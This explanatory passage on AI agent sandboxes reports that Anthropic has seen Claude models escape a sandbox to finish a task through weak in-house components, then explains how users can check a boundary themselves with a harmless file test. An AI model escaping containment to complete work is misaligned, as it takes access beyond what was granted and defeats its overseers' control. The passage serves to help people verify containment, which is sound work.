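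Sandboxes can also fail. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape one to finish a task. In its experience, the well-tested isolation software held, and the weak points were components it had built itself. Users can't tell from a settings page which kind of software their sandbox relies on.

Users can test a simple boundary much more easily than an AI reviewer, whose answer may depend on the wording of a request. They can ask the agent to create a harmless file outside the permitted folder and see whether the file appears. Michael and Roesner checked in the same way whether users could really withdraw a permission, repeating the task after revoking access to see whether it failed.
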